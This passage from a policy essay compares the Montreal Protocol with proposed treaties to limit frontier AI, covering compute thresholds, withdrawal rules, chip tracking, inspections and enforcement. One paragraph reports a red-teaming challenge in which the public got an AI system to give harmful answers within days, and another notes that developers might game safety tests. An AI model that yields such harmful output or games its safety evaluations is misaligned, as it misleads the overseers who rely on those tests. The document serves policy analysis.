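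A 2026 essay in Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, proposes taxing AI companies to create a public fund like those in which Alaska and Norway invest part of their oil revenue. The fund would share the benefits of AI more widely, but it would not pay anyone to slow down. A government that relied on AI profits might even become keener on rapid growth.

Delay would reduce profits and might also postpone cures that advanced AI could help find. Scher and colleagues would let companies continue to run existing models and would exempt systems for medicine and self-driving cars. This would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general-purpose models. Their main answer is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. That argument is strong for anyone who accepts the estimate and expects researchers to use the delay to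 make AI safer, but much weaker for those who think the risk is tiny.

### Tightening and relaxing the limits

The Montreal Protocol's expert panels reassess its limits at least every four years. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, training a model of the same ability would take one eighty-first as much compute after four years. An AI treaty would have to lower its compute limit by about 9 percent a month to keep the permitted level of ability constant.

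Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body change the limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This process is much faster than the Montreal Protocol's. But either country could block a permanent change, while under the Protocol a two-thirds majority can bind every member.

According to the essay in Resources, AI differs from climate change mainly in speed, since the greatest dangers of climate change lie decades or centuries ahead. Some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within several years. Governments took more than four years to go from the Vienna Convention on ozone to the first limits on CFCs, which may be too slow for AI. Yet Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route to their treaty, because arms control has usually developed in stages. The route begins with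 joint declarations and secure lines of communication, then adds confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The hotline that the US government announced in September 2026 resembles the secure lines of communication in the first stage.

An AI treaty would also need a way to relax its limits, which Montreal hardly needed because few people wanted CFCs back once they had good replacements. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on weapons, climate and ozone. None of them sets conditions for ending its restrictions once the problem is solved. They mainly deal with members that want to leave. Nobody has left the Montreal Protocol, but the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and in 2002 withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the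 Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members do not recognize the withdrawal.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four criteria, in order of importance: accuracy (whether the condition shows that the danger has really fallen), sovereignty (whether a government can still leave if it changes its mind), verifiability (whether everybody can tell the condition has been met) and precedent. This order is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

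| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member leaves after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
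| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members choose the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but someone has to decide how much is enough. Governments could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but they might reject the council's estimate. A specific test would be clearer but could be misleading. In an experiment Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days.

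Grey and Segerie name clear scientific consensus as one reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. AI experts are much further from agreement, and Finke expects that American and Chinese experts, if surveyed now, would give many contradictory answers about the risks and how to reduce them.

Finke therefore recommends limiting AI first and deciding later when to relax the limit. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The Vienna Convention also left the hardest decisions for later, but it imposed no limits in the meantime, and Finke thinks AI is moving too fast to go without limits while governments negotiate.

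A fixed limit could become much less effective over those five years. Finke's example restricts compute but not research, so efficiency could keep tripling every year. By the end, developers could train models that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. Progress might be slower, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas, but the limit would probably still have to fall before the five years were over.

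Finke would also let a member leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a member that saw an outsider start to build one could leave in time to respond. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Four months' notice may reassure a government that worries about outsiders, but it gives the other members little time to react if a government leaves to race. A year's notice would protect them better, provided a government determined to leave would respect it.

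### Finding a hidden training run

Scientists caught the CFC-11 producers because the gas escaped into the air, where anyone with the right instruments could measure it. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace, although large data centres use a lot of space and electricity. The table shows which data centres Scher and colleagues think investigators could find, and how long each would take to perform 10²⁴ operations. The times are scaled from their figure of two years for 16 Nvidia H100 chips and ignore the efficiency lost when more chips are connected.

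| H100 chips | Could investigators find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | With great difficulty | 2 years |

A cluster that investigators might never find could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks. At the looser limit of 10²⁷ operations, 1,000 chips would need about 32 years and 100,000 would need four months. A higher limit would be far easier to enforce, but it would allow much more capable and possibly dangerous models.

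Scher and colleagues would track chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors cannot rely on spotting data centres from outside. Within 120 days, members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a monitored facility. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared computations to check the owner's reports. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would hinder training but still let finished models run, since running a model requires much less communication than training one. Special hardware might eventually allow remote monitoring, but Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop.

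Members could also ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. If the United States and China both approved the request, the host government would have to allow access within 24 hours, so either of the two could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries would also have their own spies and satellites, but other countries would depend heavily on what those two chose to reveal.

Insiders could fill some of the gaps, and the draft treaty offers them asylum. Wasil and colleagues describe cases that support this idea. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had violated a treaty that had no inspections, and an opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. But these disclosures came only after the programmes had begun, and an AI developer might need only weeks or months to finish a banned model.

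The military value of AI makes the problem worse, because a government that cheated might gain an advantage in war, whereas a factory that cheated on CFCs made some extra money. At sensitive facilities, the draft treaty replaces some of inspectors' physical access with automated monitoring. Governments would find this easier to accept, but it would weaken human inspection where they have the strongest motive to cheat.

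### Arms control and the power to enforce

Because of these problems, many people have looked to arms control instead of environmental treaties. Scher and colleagues take much of their draft from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, which rivals negotiated without trusting each other. Wasil and colleagues likewise conclude that AI agreements will probably need strong verification, because AI may have great strategic value.

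Arms control is the better model for inspections, but its record is mixed. In 2022, Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty has since expired. Weapons treaties mainly cover things governments own. Private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to millions of customers, so an AI treaty would also need domestic licensing and trade rules like those for CFCs. Governments could use arms-control inspections to check one another and Montreal's trade rules to bring in other countries.

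The draft treaty's penalties go far beyond Montreal's. Members could start with sanctions and escalate to sabotaging or bombing data centres, including those of countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues argue that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so punishing a country afterwards would be useless. They would allow force only as a last resort and require the attacker to explain publicly what it was trying to stop. Even so, an attack based on faulty intelligence could start a war, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres might not be credible.

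*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) includes a more peaceful model, the World Trade Organization's system of binding arbitration. Arbitration might settle a dispute over an incomplete report, but it would be too slow for a training run that took 12 days.

Whoever enforced the treaty would also have enormous power. At first, the United States and China alone would choose the head of the technical body, and each could veto its decisions. Together they could amend the treaty without any other member's consent. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, whoever controlled the first superintelligence, which could be as few as one to ten people, might have far more power. But this does not justify giving every other country so little say. Developing and developed countries share control of the Multilateral Fund equally, and the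 International Atomic Energy Agency has a 35-member board, with 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. A broader council might act more slowly, but other governments would have more reason to trust it.

### A safer product to sell

According to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, the Montreal Protocol encouraged a worldwide search for alternatives to CFCs by setting deadlines for phasing them out without choosing their replacements. An AI treaty would be easier to accept if developers could find a safer product that served the same customers.

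AI systems built for a single purpose, such as discovering drugs or diagnosing disease, could replace general-purpose models for some tasks. Scher and colleagues would encourage such systems. But many customers want one system that can write, program and answer questions, and a collection of specialized tools would be a poor substitute. Companies could also keep selling their existing models, but their products would then stop improving.

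A closer equivalent would be a general-purpose AI with a mathematical proof of safety. Finke describes a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to extract the algorithms a trained model has learned, then check them against formal safety requirements. Many developers consider this unworkable. DuPont had made progress on CFC substitutes in the laboratory before it supported international limits, but nobody has yet shown that a provably safe system could match today's leading models.

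A limit on compute might also encourage innovation that doesn't reduce the danger. Chemical companies could get around the CFC limits by inventing refrigerants that did less damage to the ozone layer, but an AI company could find a way to train an equally dangerous model with less compute.

Regulators could encourage safer designs by making them cheaper to build. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that developers buy permits for large training runs and need fewer of them if independent tests show that their safeguards are good. Suppose two companies each want to use 10²⁵ operations. If regulators multiply the safer company's permit requirement by 0.5 and the other's by 2, the safer company pays a quarter as much. Governments could spend the permit revenue on testing and auditing in poorer countries.

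Christoph's multiplier resembles the way the Montreal Protocol weights chemicals by the damage they do to ozone. Chemists can measure that damage, but a safety score would depend on tests that companies might learn to pass without making their models safer. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not a measure of harm and that developers might split up their training runs to avoid the rules.

### The devices compared

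| Montreal device | Condition that helped it work | Does the condition hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on production and consumption | Governments could measure the chemicals, and each kilogram did a constant amount of damage | Partly. Governments can count compute, but the same amount produces more capable models each year |
| Trade restrictions against non-parties | A few firms made the chemicals, and members benefited from carrying out the threat | For most countries, which depend on imported chips. Much less for China, and hardly at all for the United States |
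| Payments and shared technology | The extra costs were modest and possible to calculate, and the shared technology was safe | For countries far from the frontier, if members share carefully. Not for the leaders |
| Expert panels and adjustable limits | Scientists largely agreed, the damage built up slowly, and a majority could bind everyone | Mostly not. Experts disagree, AI changes quickly, and the leading powers would probably insist on vetoes |
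| Independent detection | CFCs escaped into air that anyone could sample | No. Inspectors would have to track chips and enter data centres |
| Substitutes | The same companies could sell replacements that met the same needs | Only for some specialized uses so far |
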